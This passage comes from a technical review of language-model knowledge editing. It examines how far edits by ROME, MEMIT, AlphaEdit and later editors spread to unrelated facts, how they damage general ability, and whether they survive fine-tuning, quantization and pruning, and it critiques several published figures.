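A cap on $\|\delta\|$ also does not ensure that the input keeps its meaning. It only limits the distance in embedding space, where most points do not correspond to any text that a user could type. To find the limit, the paper proposes increasing the perturbation until a separate model judges that the output's meaning has changed. This still requires the judgement that the norm was supposed to replace. It also bases that judgement on the tested model's output, so a change that reverses the input's meaning would count as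 harmless if the output still meant the same.

Negation is such a change. Training a model to give the same answer to every prompt near the edited one could make it even less sensitive to the difference between "is" and "is not". A defence against both kinds of failure would also need to train the model on negated prompts and penalise it for giving the new answer to them.

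## How far does an edit spread beyond its target?

CounterFact uses neighbourhood prompts to test whether an edit has spread to related facts. If the edit makes Michael Jordan a baseball player, for example, a neighbourhood prompt could be about Kobe Bryant's sport. The neighbourhood score is the share of these prompts for which the edited model still ranks the right answer above the edit's new one. After single edits to GPT-J, ROME scores 79% and MEMIT 82%. The unedited model scores 83%, so the edits seem to have spread very little.

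Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, found two ways an edit can spread that this score misses. In their example, ROME edits a small GPT-2 model to place the Louvre in Rome. If the Louvre is mentioned earlier in the text, the edited model also completes "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Neighbourhood prompts don't mention the edited subject, so they cannot detect this. The edit also makes related words such as "Vatican" more likely, but the score compares only the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome".

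### Mentioning the edit first

CounterFact+, an extension of the CounterFact benchmark, adds a sentence stating the edit before each neighbourhood prompt. If the edit makes English the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, the model reads a sentence saying so and then completes "The native language of Montesquieu is", where the right answer is still French. This tests locality under distribution shift, so the unedited model's drop in accuracy matters here too.

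| Model and editor | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Drop (points) | Drop beyond the unedited model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 83% | 63% | 20 | |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% | 25 | 5 |
| ROME | 79% | 33% | 46 | 26 |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% | 42 | 22 |
| GPT2-XL, unedited | 78% | 52% | 26 | |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 71% | 38% | 33 | 7 |
| ROME | 76% | 14% | 62 | 36 |
| MEMIT | 77% | 32% | 45 | 19 |

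The unedited models lose 20 to 26 points, perhaps because they tend to repeat a word that has just appeared. Even after subtracting this drop, ROME and MEMIT lose far more than constrained fine-tuning. ROME's 14% on GPT2-XL is well below the 50% that random ranking would give, so the edited model usually ranks the new answer higher even for people the edit did not target. Fine-tuning goes from worst or tied for worst on CounterFact to best on CounterFact+, although it is also the editor that generalizes poorly to paraphrases.

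This leak may follow from ROME's update formula. The added sentence contains the edited name, whose key receives the full edit, and later attention steps can carry the result to the end of the prompt. But the sentence also contains "English", so the edited model may instead copy that word more readily than before. A prefix that mentions Darrieux without naming a language would distinguish the two explanations. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues made only one edit at a time, so these figures don't measure leaks that build up over many edits.

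### Comparing whole output distributions

To catch changes like the one to "Vatican", they compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the unedited model's distribution $P$ and the edited model's distribution $P^*$ over the vocabulary $\mathcal W$:

$$\mathrm{NKL}=\sum_{w\in\mathcal W}P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}$$

It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Suppose a model can complete "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of" in just four ways, with these invented probabilities:

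| Next word | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| basketball | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| baseball | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| football | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| softball | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The neighbourhood score doesn't change, because basketball is still more likely than baseball. The first two rows add nothing to the divergence, but the other two add $0.25\ln 5-0.05\ln 5\approx0.32$, so the divergence detects that the edit has pushed probability towards a word related to baseball.

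The divergence compares both models on the same prompt, so there is no separate baseline to subtract. It was about five times as high on CounterFact+ as on CounterFact for ROME on GPT-J and eleven times as high for MEMIT, but only 1.6 times as high for constrained fine-tuning. The absolute values are puzzlingly small, at $3.5\times10^{-6}$ on CounterFact and $1.8\times10^{-5}$ on CounterFact+ for ROME. The code probably averaged over the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens instead of summing. The sums would be about 0.2 and 0.9, which fits much better with a model that changes its preferred answer on so many prompts.

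A high divergence does not always mean wrong answers, since harmless shifts between synonyms also raise it. On CounterFact+ with GPT2-XL, MEMIT had a slightly lower divergence than fine-tuning but also a lower neighbourhood score. *KLOD* has since applied the idea to editing. It tries to limit drift in the output distribution during fine-tuning, on the reasoning that small shifts among non-target tokens may accumulate over many edits.

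### Adding noise to the prompt's embeddings

CounterFact+ still depends on written prompts, and nobody can write enough of them to cover everything near an edited fact. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, therefore generate test inputs without writing any text. Their benchmark, EVK-Bench (for "embedding-virtualized knowledge"), takes a CounterFact prompt, looks up the embedding of each token, and adds random noise:

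$$\tilde E=E+\Delta,\qquad \Delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

The rows of $E$ are the token embeddings, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise, which is drawn independently for each number in an embedding. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", subject drift adds noise only to the tokens of "Michael Jordan", relation drift adds it only to those of "plays the sport of", and all drift adds it to every token. The benchmark uses $\sigma=0.3$ and has three noisy versions of each of 2,000 prompts, for a total of 6,000 inputs.

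These inputs have no correct answer, so the benchmark measures how much the edit changes the model's internal state. Embedding stability is the cosine similarity between the final hidden states of the unedited and edited models at the last token, multiplied by 100. Text stability is the same measure on 5,000 written prompts that relate to the edited facts but have no single right answer. The table shows LLaMA3-8B after 1,000 edits. EVK-Edit, the paper's own editor, is AlphaEdit with an added penalty for changing the model's output on noisy inputs.

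| Editor | Edit success | Locality (CounterFact) | Embedding stability | Text stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 6.7 | 90.0 | 100 | 100 |
| ROME | 75.1 | 45.2 | 52.1 | 50.6 |
| MEMIT | 94.3 | 70.1 | 83.7 | 71.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.6 | 77.2 | 83.3 | 74.0 |
| EVK-Edit | 98.8 | 80.0 | 84.4 | 74.7 |

Liu and colleagues contrast the stability scores with edit success, which is often above 90, and conclude that standard benchmarks may overestimate how robust editors are. But edit success measures whether the edit works, while stability measures what else it changes. Locality is a closer comparison, and the gap shrinks or reverses when it is used instead. AlphaEdit's embedding stability on GPT2-XL is 67.7, against a locality of 70.1, and on LLaMA3 its stability is 6 points higher than its locality. Even this comparison is loose, because locality counts prompts and stability measures an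 angle. A stability score of 83 corresponds to about 34 degrees, which doesn't show how many answers changed.

The benchmark also adds little information about how the editors rank. On GPT2-XL and GPT-J, the six editors rank in the same order by embedding stability as by ordinary locality, and on LLaMA3 only AlphaEdit's position differs.

A more basic problem is that many of the noisy inputs may lie within the edit scope. Relation drift leaves the name "Michael Jordan" intact, so the edit should still apply. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, every noisy input approaches the edited prompt, and a perfect stability score would then mean that the edit had failed. *Beyond Binary Edits* trains the model to treat slightly perturbed embeddings like the original prompt, whereas EVK-Bench counts any change in the model's response to them as damage. Both may be right at different noise levels, but someone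 has to establish the level at which inputs leave the edit scope.

### Does a noisy embedding correspond to any real input?

Adding random noise to a word's embedding almost never produces the embedding of another word, because a vocabulary is a finite set of points in embedding space. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their inputs need not correspond to any written fact. A perturbed embedding could still be useful if the model treated it like a nearby word or a related person, but they do not test whether it does.

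The noisy inputs may not represent other real subjects. The ROME paper used the same kind of noise to stop a model from recognising a subject, and enough of it makes Jordan unrecognisable rather than turning him into Bryant. Whether $\sigma=0.3$ is enough depends on the usual distance between token embeddings, which varies between models, yet the benchmark uses the same value for all three. As evidence of broad coverage, the benchmark's paper shows a two-dimensional map on which the noisy inputs occupy different regions from the neighbourhood prompts, but the map would look much the same if no real text ever reached those regions.

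It would be useful to measure how often the unedited model still gives its original answer as $\sigma$ rises, and to repeat the benchmark at several noise levels. The paper varies $\sigma$ only in its editor. Reducing the editor's noise from 0.5 to 0.1 raised locality on LLaMA3 from 77.7% to 80.3% and lowered generalization from 90.9% to 90.2%. So the noisy inputs seem to help during editing, whatever they represent. Text stability is easier to defend as a measure of damage because users could type its prompts.

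### Damage to general ability

Edits can also affect abilities unrelated to the edited facts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, ran general benchmarks on edited models and found that the editing methods of the time preserved general ability for only a few dozen edits. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions held up better, but editing weakened safety even in models with safety training. Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024), in *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, found that five edited models became less confident about the properties of Asian and African subjects. Editing a person's birthplace, citizenship or gender also damaged the models' knowledge of unrelated facts, such as the person's field of work.

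AlphaEdit was designed to prevent such damage, and its developers reported stable general ability up to 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan largely confirmed this, then continued to 10,000 edits on GPT-J, GPT2-XL, Llama3-8B and Llama3.2-3B, testing after every 1,000. Their tests included MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Llama3-8B started with the highest scores and lost the most. Its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 on MMLU. On BoolQ it fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, dropping sharply after about 5,000 edits. GPT-J and GPT2-XL were steadier, but their scores on several tasks were low to begin with.

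A score below 0.1 suggests that Llama3-8B had largely stopped giving usable answers, which is worse than forgetting facts, since guessing on yes-or-no questions would get about half of them right. The model's writing also supports this reading. Suresh and Hariharan found that a fault in the test code was garbling the generated text. Fixing it seemed to restore the unedited models' output, but the edited models still wrote incoherently, even at edit counts where edit success, generalization and locality all matched the published values.

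Edit scores can improve while general ability gets worse. Between 5,000 and 10,000 edits, Llama3-8B's edit success on CounterFact recovered from 49% to 69%, while its MMLU score kept falling. The same model's score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. Because this is a single score, the drop could mean that the model became too compliant, too cautious or incoherent.

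Several editors from 2026 do much better. *GEdit*, the method in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026), lowered a LLaMA model's MMLU score from 62% to 58% over 10,000 edits, while competing methods lowered it to 10% within a few thousand. The test used only 200 MMLU questions, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the 4-point drop could be chance. A model edited 5,000 times with *EngramEdit* (2026) kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks, but lost more on one of them, paraphrase recognition. In *More Edits, More Stable* (2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct largely kept its scores on five language-understanding tasks through up to 30,000 edits with each of three editors, including UltraEdit and RLEdit.

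The damage to a model depends on more than the number of edits, however. *ManiEdit* (2026) writes passages of free text into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct instead of single-answer facts. With RECT, an editor that limits the size of the weight changes, the model's MMLU accuracy fell from 70.4% to 9.3% within 100 edits. Guessing would give about 25%, so here too the model had probably stopped answering properly. With ManiEdit's own editor, the model stayed stable for all 500 edits. All these favourable results come from the editors' developers, and independent tests like Suresh and Hariharan's would be more convincing.

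### Weighing evidence after 1,000 edits

An edited model can keep its benchmark scores and still change in other important ways. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) studies how edited models answer questions about unedited facts when given documents that contradict their stored knowledge. This matters for systems that search a document collection before answering, because the model has to use either its stored knowledge or the retrieved text when the two conflict.

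He made 1,000 sequential CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then tested it on 174 facts about other subjects, all of which the unedited model knew well. For each question $q$ and passage $c$, he calculated

$$M(q,c)=\log P(y_{\text{alt}}\mid q,c)-\log P(y_{\text{mem}}\mid q,c),$$

where $y_{\text{mem}}$ is the answer the unedited model remembers and $y_{\text{alt}}$ a competing one. A positive value means that the model prefers the competing answer. Some passages agree with the model's memory. The others present the competing answer as a genuine update, as a plain false claim, or as a false claim with unsupported authority. A good model should accept the updates and reject the false claims.

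The average of $M$ can hide the change because $M$ rises for some facts and falls for others. Anand therefore measures how widely $M$ varies across facts. He also tests whether the model's confidence, the absolute value of $M$, still identifies its better decisions. Suppose a system accepts the model's most confident decisions first, then gradually accepts less confident ones. Plotting the error rate against the share of decisions accepted gives a risk–coverage curve, and the area under it rises if confident decisions become less reliable. Shrinking every value of $M$ by the same factor would reduce their spread but leave this area unchanged.

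To separate the effect of editing from general damage, he added random noise to the weights of the same layers. In one version, the noise matched the size of an edit's weight changes, and in five others it ranged from mild to severe. In the table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The spread figures are for plain false claims.

| Qwen2.5-7B after 1,000 edits or noise | MMLU | Perplexity | Spread, relative to unedited | Rise in area |
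|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 62.75% | 9.8 | 100% | 0 |
| Noise matched in size | 62.50% | 9.9 | 98% | 0.005 |
| Gentle LoRA | 62.75% | 29.0 | 64% | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.5 | 62% | 0.102 |
| Most severe noise | 37.25% | 26.0 | not reported | 0.088 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50% | 30.7 | 53% | 0.164 |

The gentle LoRA model has exactly the same MMLU score as the unedited one, yet the area rose about twenty times as much as with the matched noise. Anand treats this as his cleanest result. But the edit also tripled the model's perplexity, so it did damage the model. Noise that raised perplexity to a similar level increased the area by 0.088, not far below LoRA's 0.107, though it also wrecked the MMLU score. The identical MMLU scores are also weak evidence that the edit did no damage, because the test was probably small. All of Anand's MMLU scores are multiples of 0.25 points, which suggests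 400 questions and a standard error of about 2.4 points.

The MEMIT result is stronger evidence because the area rose almost as much as with LoRA, while perplexity rose only from 9.8 to 11.5. Anand also compared MEMIT with noise that reduced the MMLU score slightly more (56.5%). MEMIT's spread was still lower by 37 percentage points on plain false claims, with a 95% interval of 28 to 45. Both editors made the model worse at telling good evidence from bad, although LoRA made it rely more on its memory and MEMIT made it rely more on documents.

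MEMIT changes five layers, and no single one accounts for its effect. Applying the change to any one layer alone barely changed the spread, and undoing the change in any one layer reversed only about half of the loss. Checking the edited layers one at a time would therefore have missed the problem.

The pattern held on ZsRE, where the area rose by 0.074 with LoRA, though only 66 facts passed the filter. On Mistral-7B, making the same 1,000 edits in three different orders raised the area by 0.047, 0.090 and 0.149, so the direction is clear, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

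Anand then tested the models with a search system that gave each model the same three documents per question, one correct, one out of date and one deliberately misleading. Accuracy was 59.2% for the unedited model, 47.1% after LoRA edits and 45.4% after MEMIT edits. Real searches would rarely return such a misleading mix. He also reports no results from this test for the noisy models, so it cannot separate the effects of editing from those of general damage. The test does connect the probability measure to answers a user would see.

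AlphaEdit's row shows a different problem, an MMLU score of 27.5%, which is close to guessing. Three of the study's five model-editor combinations fell to that level after 1,000 edits, while edit success stayed at 100% and locality looked normal. In Yang and colleagues' sequential tests on QAEdit, by contrast, low edit success would have been a warning. AlphaEdit's collapse also varied with the set-up. Two other orderings of the same edits gave MMLU scores of 24.5% and 51.75%, and a run that apparently used batches of 200 kept 57.5%. Anand estimated the editors' statistics from 20,000 text samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have weakened AlphaEdit's protection. His result is therefore a warning about AlphaEdit's reliability in a particular set-up, not a measure of its usual performance.

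### Lost ability or lost robustness?

Most of this damage is lost ability, because the edited model scores lower on an unchanged benchmark. Lost robustness, measured by $E$, is how much more the edited model's score drops under shift than the unedited model's does. Measuring it also requires a shifted copy of the benchmark, such as one with typing errors.

For image classifiers, Brown and colleagues ran shifted benchmarks before and after editing to calculate the original-task penalty. No published study seems to do the same for language models with shifted or adversarial versions of a standard benchmark. Luo and colleagues come closest with their misleading questions. They also report a test of "out-of-distribution" robustness, but it measures locality, because it uses ordinary, unshifted MMLU questions from subjects unrelated to the edit. In one such comparison, accuracy fell from 63.0%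 to 61.6% as the number of LoRA training examples rose from 1 to 1,000.

CounterFact+ meets the requirement for neighbouring facts, because it provides scores with and without the added sentence for both models. Anand's search test nearly meets it for unedited facts, but lacks the edited models' accuracy on the same questions without documents, so forgotten facts may account for some of the 12 to 14 points they lost.

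Such tests would be most informative for the newest editors, which can leave a model still scoring 58% on MMLU after 10,000 edits. That model could have become much more fragile without the ordinary benchmark showing it, whereas a model that scores 10% has almost no accuracy left to lose to typing errors.

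## Does an edit survive later changes to the weights?

People who deploy an edited model usually change it further. They may fine-tune it for a new task, store its weights at lower precision to save memory (quantization), or set some of its weights to zero (pruning). Each of these changes can serve as a weight-perturbation test if a tester scores the model on the edited facts before and after.

Anand also perturbed weights, but with random noise, which behaves differently. Let $\mathcal L$ be the loss on an edited fact, $\theta'$ the edited weights and $\varepsilon$ a small later change. Then

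$$\mathcal L(\theta'+\varepsilon)\approx\mathcal L(\theta')+g^{\top}\varepsilon+\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^{\top}H\varepsilon,$$

where $g$ is the slope of the loss and $H$ its curvature. Random noise points uphill as often as downhill, so the middle term averages out and only the curvature does harm. Fine-tuning follows the gradients of its own training data, which may keep pointing uphill for the edit over thousands of steps. Quantization and pruning depend on the weights themselves. Rounding, for example, can return an edited weight to exactly the value that the unedited weight would have had. An edit that withstands random noise can therefore still fail against any of the three.

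### Fine-tuning an edited model

The broadest test comes from *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* by Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025). They applied up to 10,000 edits to each model, mainly with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, then fine-tuned the edited models on 170,000 commonsense questions. Their 216 configurations include full fine-tuning, LoRA, and DoRA, a variant of LoRA that treats the length and direction of the weights separately.

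The loss of edit success after fine-tuning varies widely. GPT-J with 100 MEMIT edits on zsRE went from 99.07% edit success to 97.95% after full fine-tuning, while Llama2 with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits went from 93.23% to 50.45% after LoRA. These cases differ in model, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method, so the table below holds the dataset (zsRE) and the number of edits (1,000) constant.

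| Model | Editor | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.10% | 84.53% | 98.74% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.31% | 84.74% | 98.98% |
| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 77.85% | 43.51% | 81.22% |
| GPT2-XL | AlphaEdit | 93.13% | 54.52% | 24.74% |
| Llama2 | MEMIT | 51.38% | 46.52% | 10.22% |
| Llama2 | AlphaEdit | 93.23% | 50.45% | 24.36% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning removes the most edits, which is true of Llama2 but not of GPT-J, where full fine-tuning did almost no harm and LoRA did much more. They took the settings for each method from earlier papers, so the methods may not have changed the weights by equal amounts.

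Their conclusion that AlphaEdit's edits are easier to remove than MEMIT's also needs qualifying. On Llama2, LoRA lowered AlphaEdit's success by 43 points and MEMIT's by only 5, but MEMIT started low and still finished 4 points below AlphaEdit. With 100 edits, both editors started high and AlphaEdit did finish lower (57.96% against 76.30%). On GPT-J, the two are indistinguishable in the table. On GPT2-XL, LoRA removed a slightly smaller share of AlphaEdit's success than of MEMIT's, while full fine-tuning removed most of AlphaEdit's and none of MEMIT's.

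The paper's summary figures are less reliable than the individual scores. The LoRA and DoRA columns in its table of relative losses appear to be swapped, and correcting them would reverse the finding that DoRA removes slightly more edits. Two DoRA scores are also identical to the scores before fine-tuning, so it's safer not to rank the two methods. One row of CounterFact results for MEMIT on Llama2 repeats the zsRE row. The text calls the 43-point fall on Llama2 the largest, but the score for AlphaEdit's 100 zsRE edits on GPT2-XL fell 79 points, from 97.18% to 18.04%, after full fine-tuning.

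The CounterFact scores, for which random ranking would give about 50%, suggest what replaces a lost edit. After full fine-tuning, AlphaEdit scored 19 to 22% on GPT2-XL, so the model again mostly ranked the old answers above the new ones. Llama2 ended between 47% and 49% with either editor, excluding the repeated row. Because these scores are so consistently near 50%, it seems more likely that the model no longer distinguishes the two answers than that it kept half its edits.

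The training data also matters. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require several steps, edit success was usually lower than after fine-tuning on the commonsense questions. The largest gap was 14 points, for 100 MEMIT edits on GPT-J. The researchers suggest that knowledge-rich data damages edits more, though some of its facts may have contradicted the edits.

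### Counting the edits that flip

A change in average edit success can hide losses, because some failed edits start working after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues therefore introduce the Edit Flip Ratio, the share of successful edits that fail afterwards:

$$\mathrm{EFR}=\Pr\big(s_i^{\text{after}}=0\,\big|\,s_i^{\text{before}}=1\big)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if edit $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose 90 of 100 edits succeed at first. Fine-tuning then breaks 18 of those and fixes 6 of the 10 that failed. Edit success falls 12 points, from 90% to 78%, but the flip ratio is 18/90, or 20%.

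If $S$ is edit success before fine-tuning, the loss is at most $S\cdot\mathrm{EFR}$ and at least $S\cdot\mathrm{EFR}-(1-S)$, where $1-S$ is the share of edits that had failed before fine-tuning and could recover. In the example, the loss must be between 8 and 18 points.

Several published values fall outside these limits. With 100 MEMIT edits on GPT-J, CounterFact edit success was 100% both before and after LoRA, yet the reported flip ratio is 3%. With 10,000 edits, the reported flip ratio is 22.39% and the loss is 4.76 points, although only 0.9% of the edits had failed before LoRA and could have recovered. Cheng and colleagues attribute such gaps to recovered edits, but too few edits had failed to explain them. Perhaps the flip ratio uses a stricter definition of success than the main score. One zsRE entry, which pairs a flip ratio of zero with a 66-point loss, must be a mistake. The flip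 ratio is still worth using, as long as it and the main score use the same definition of success.

An edit that failed at first can appear to work after fine-tuning. In one case, the edited model gave "United States" as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, but after fine-tuning it gave the intended answer, "English". Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removed other edits that had been suppressing this one. They also found that edits with common answers, such as "English" and "piano", survived more often than edits with rare ones, such as "Lecanorales", an order of lichens. A fine-tuned model might produce common answers without any edit, so the comparison should include a model with the same fine-tuning and no edits.

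### Are edited facts weaker than learned ones?

Fine-tuning also makes models forget things they learned in pretraining. To test whether edits are forgotten more easily, Wen and Zhang (2025) compared 50 edited facts with 100 unedited ones in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. Before editing, GPT-2 XL predicted all 150 correctly with high confidence. Wen and Zhang edited the 50 facts with ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning of a single layer, or MALMEN, a learned editor. They then fine-tuned the edited models on web text, true CounterFact statements, film reviews or instructions.

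To control this comparison, Wen and Zhang trained every model until it reached a fixed score on the new task, so each model learned roughly the same amount. They also removed training texts that shared content words with the tested facts, so that the new data would not directly contradict the edits.

Every edit worked at first. Editing lowered the share of unedited facts the model knew from 100% to about 80%, and fine-tuning barely changed it. Edited facts generally survived fine-tuning less well. MALMEN came closest to closing this gap, with edited and unedited facts surviving about equally well on three of the four tasks. ROME did best on the CounterFact statements, which have the same format as its edits, and poorly on the other tasks. The comparison slightly favours the unedited facts, because the model had already lost about a fifth of them, probably the weakest, before fine-tuning began.

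The model's confidence was a bad guide to which facts would last. In ROME's case, the edited answers had a probability above 99% before fine-tuning and the unedited ones only about 60%. One edit changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple:

| Stage | Most likely answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | Microsoft 25.8%, Nokia 20.1% |
| After the edit | Apple 99.2%, Nokia 0.4% |
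| After 0.4 passes through the web text | Apple 29.7%, Intel 17.9% |
| After 2 passes | Intel 24.7%, Nokia 14.7% |

The original answer, "Microsoft", did not return. Wen and Zhang often found that the model switched to a related word instead of the original answer. Cheng and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an edit changed an artist's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia and the fine-tuned model answered "London". A test that checks only for the old answer would miss these failures.

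### Which layers does fine-tuning have to change?

Wen and Zhang could protect single edits by freezing layers. When they fine-tuned only the layers after the 40th of GPT-2 XL's 48, the model kept edited facts just as well as unedited ones. Fine-tuning five layers at a time damaged the edits most when the five were centred on the edited layer. Freezing layers makes the model learn the new task more slowly, and it would not work if earlier edits already occupied every layer.

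Cheng and colleagues report the opposite for AlphaEdit on Llama2. After 1,000 CounterFact edits, edit success was 90.55% when they fine-tuned all layers, 57.80% when they fine-tuned only the edited layers, and 60.30% when they fine-tuned only the others. They explain that training fewer layers forces larger changes in each.

But the 90.55% probably belongs to another model. The paper's main results give exactly that score for GPT2-XL after DoRA, and the 98% for 100 edits also matches GPT2-XL. For Llama2 after DoRA, the main results are 56.90%, and 61% for 100 edits. With those figures, the surprising result disappears, because freezing the edited layers preserves somewhat more edits than fine-tuning everything, which agrees with Wen and Zhang.

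The experiment also casts doubt on the "null-space vulnerability" that Cheng and colleagues propose to explain why AlphaEdit loses edits. They argue that AlphaEdit writes into directions that preserved knowledge doesn't use, and that the edit is prone to shrink or rotate because fine-tuning concentrates on other directions. But if fine-tuning mostly avoids the directions that hold the edit, the edit ought to be safer. And when only the other layers changed, edit success still fell to about 60% even though AlphaEdit's update stayed exactly as it was, so shrinking or rotation can't explain that loss.

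A more likely cause is that fine-tuning earlier layers changes the key that reaches the edited layer. Suppose it moves Jordan's key in the toy layer from $(1,0)$ to $(0.8,\,0.3)$. With evenly spread keys, the moved key still receives 0.8 of the edit, the output is $(0.3,\,0.8)$, and the answer remains baseball. If Bryant's key is protected, that share drops to 0.4, the output is $(0.7,\,0.4)$, and the answer returns to basketball. Protecting Bryant's key makes the edit depend on a smaller part of Jordan's key, so the same movement weakens the edit more. The effect may be much weaker in real layers, which have far more directions.

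Experiments could separate these explanations. A tester could restore the edited layers' weights from just before fine-tuning. If the edits returned, the damage would be in those layers. Feeding the old keys into the fine-tuned layers would show whether changes in the keys caused the damage. A direct test of the null-space explanation could add noise of equal size inside and outside the null space and compare the losses, using MEMIT edits with the same starting success as a control.

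Existing measurements of activations don't settle the question. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the models' internal activations much more than editing did, and in a nearly unrelated direction. Edits that later disappeared had changed the activations less than edits that survived. Each group contained only 20 prompts, but the result suggests that a weak edit is easier to erase, whichever direction it changes the activations in.

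### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores each weight as one of a small number of values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give this rule for rounding a block of weights to $N$ bits:

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\mathrm{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

If the largest weight in the block is 0.8, the step $\Delta$ is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. Suppose an edit moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. At 4 bits, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears, but it survives at 8 bits because they round to different values.

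Zhang and colleagues studied unlearning (removing knowledge) rather than editing. Models unlearned with methods that also tried to preserve their other abilities retained 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Unlearning methods usually make tiny changes to all the weights, so many weights round to the same value as they would have before unlearning. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) likewise argues that 8-bit steps are often fine enough to capture such changes, while 4-bit steps hide them.

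Quantization may be less of a danger to model edits. ROME and MEMIT concentrate their changes in a few layers, and rounding doesn't always erase a small change. Moving a weight from 0.34 to 0.36 crosses the boundary at 0.35, so the 4-bit value jumps from 0.3 to 0.4. If the original weights are spread evenly between the boundaries, a change of one fifth of a step moves one weight in five by a full step. The average change is correct, although individual weights are off. An edit that changes thousands of weights in a coordinated way could therefore survive fairly well.

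*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) proposes the Bin-Change Fraction, the share of changed weights that move by at least half a 4-bit quantization step. This measure would also suit edits. It only approximates the share whose rounded value changes, because that also depends on where each weight started. Comparing the rounded weights before and after the edit would give the exact share.

### Compressing before or after the edit

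Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, tested quantization and pruning on edited models. They made ten batches of 50 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B with fine-tuning, LoRA or MEMIT, and compressed the model either before or after each batch. To compress it, they either pruned the weights with Wanda or SparseGPT or quantized them with GPTQ or AWQ.

Let $\kappa_{ec}$ be edit success when editing comes first and $\kappa_{ce}$ when compression comes first. For a single compression setting, their two measures are

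$$\text{order-free error}=1-\max(\kappa_{ec},\kappa_{ce}),\qquad \text{order sensitivity}=|\kappa_{ec}-\kappa_{ce}|.$$

The paper describes the first measure as the best case, but its formula uses a minimum. The reported results are possible only with a maximum, because a minimum would give MEMIT with Wanda 119% edit success in one order. The table converts both measures back into edit success and lists the better order first.

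| Compression | Fine-tuning | LoRA | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 25% of weights removed | 99% / 96% | 95% / 87% | 95% / 71% |
| SparseGPT, 25% of weights removed | 99% / 96% | 86% / 85% | 91% / 87% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 99% / 95% | 100% / 92% | 93% / 92% |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 79% / 43% | 58% / 21% | 84% / 81% |

Edits can survive four-bit storage, since AWQ kept at least 92% in either order. GPTQ did far more damage to fine-tuning and LoRA edits. MMLU accuracy was 58 to 59% with both quantizers in the better order, so a general benchmark would not have revealed the difference. The same problem appears when Wanda is used with MEMIT, where the order changed edit success by 24 points but barely affected MMLU.

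Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that editing before compressing was generally better with GPTQ, while compressing first was better with AWQ and usually with pruning. Stronger compression did more harm, and losses from quantization were steepest between 4 and 2 bits.

With most of the compression methods, however, "compressing first" means compressing twice. The model had to be decompressed for editing, so the researchers compressed it again afterwards. The edit therefore goes through compression in both orders. The orders differ in whether the editor worked on weights that compression had already altered, which might make the second compression less disruptive. The edit-first result is the relevant one for someone who wants to know whether a finished edit will survive deployment.

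Newer results mostly come from slightly different tests. In *LadderEdit* (2026), storing 2,000 zsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B at 8 bits instead of 16 lowered the average editing score only from 0.94 to 0.93. But this rounded the separate LoRA factors that hold the edits, not the model's own weights, so it could not round an edited weight and its original to the same value. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) learned its changes at 16 bits and then quantized the whole model to 8. The model's score on one unlearning benchmark fell from 0.770 to 0.762, and its MMLU score fell from 57.7% to 57.1%. The losses were larger at 4 bits, though still small. Applying the method after quantization worked slightly better than applying it before.

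In *CACHE-UK*, Lakra and Feng (2026) edited facts about British companies in a model already quantized to 4 bits. All five editors reached nearly 100% edit success, so the edits registered, but success on paraphrases was only 12 to 28%. Lakra and Feng argue that an update smaller than the rounding step is effectively lost. Quantization may have contributed to the low paraphrase scores, but they did not run the same edits at full precision, where weak generalization is also common. Their own method, which writes edits into a small adapter beside the 4-bit weights, had the best score, based on a single run.

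### Training an edit to withstand changed weights

An editor could prepare for later changes by looking for weights whose neighbours also give the new answer. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) does this during training:

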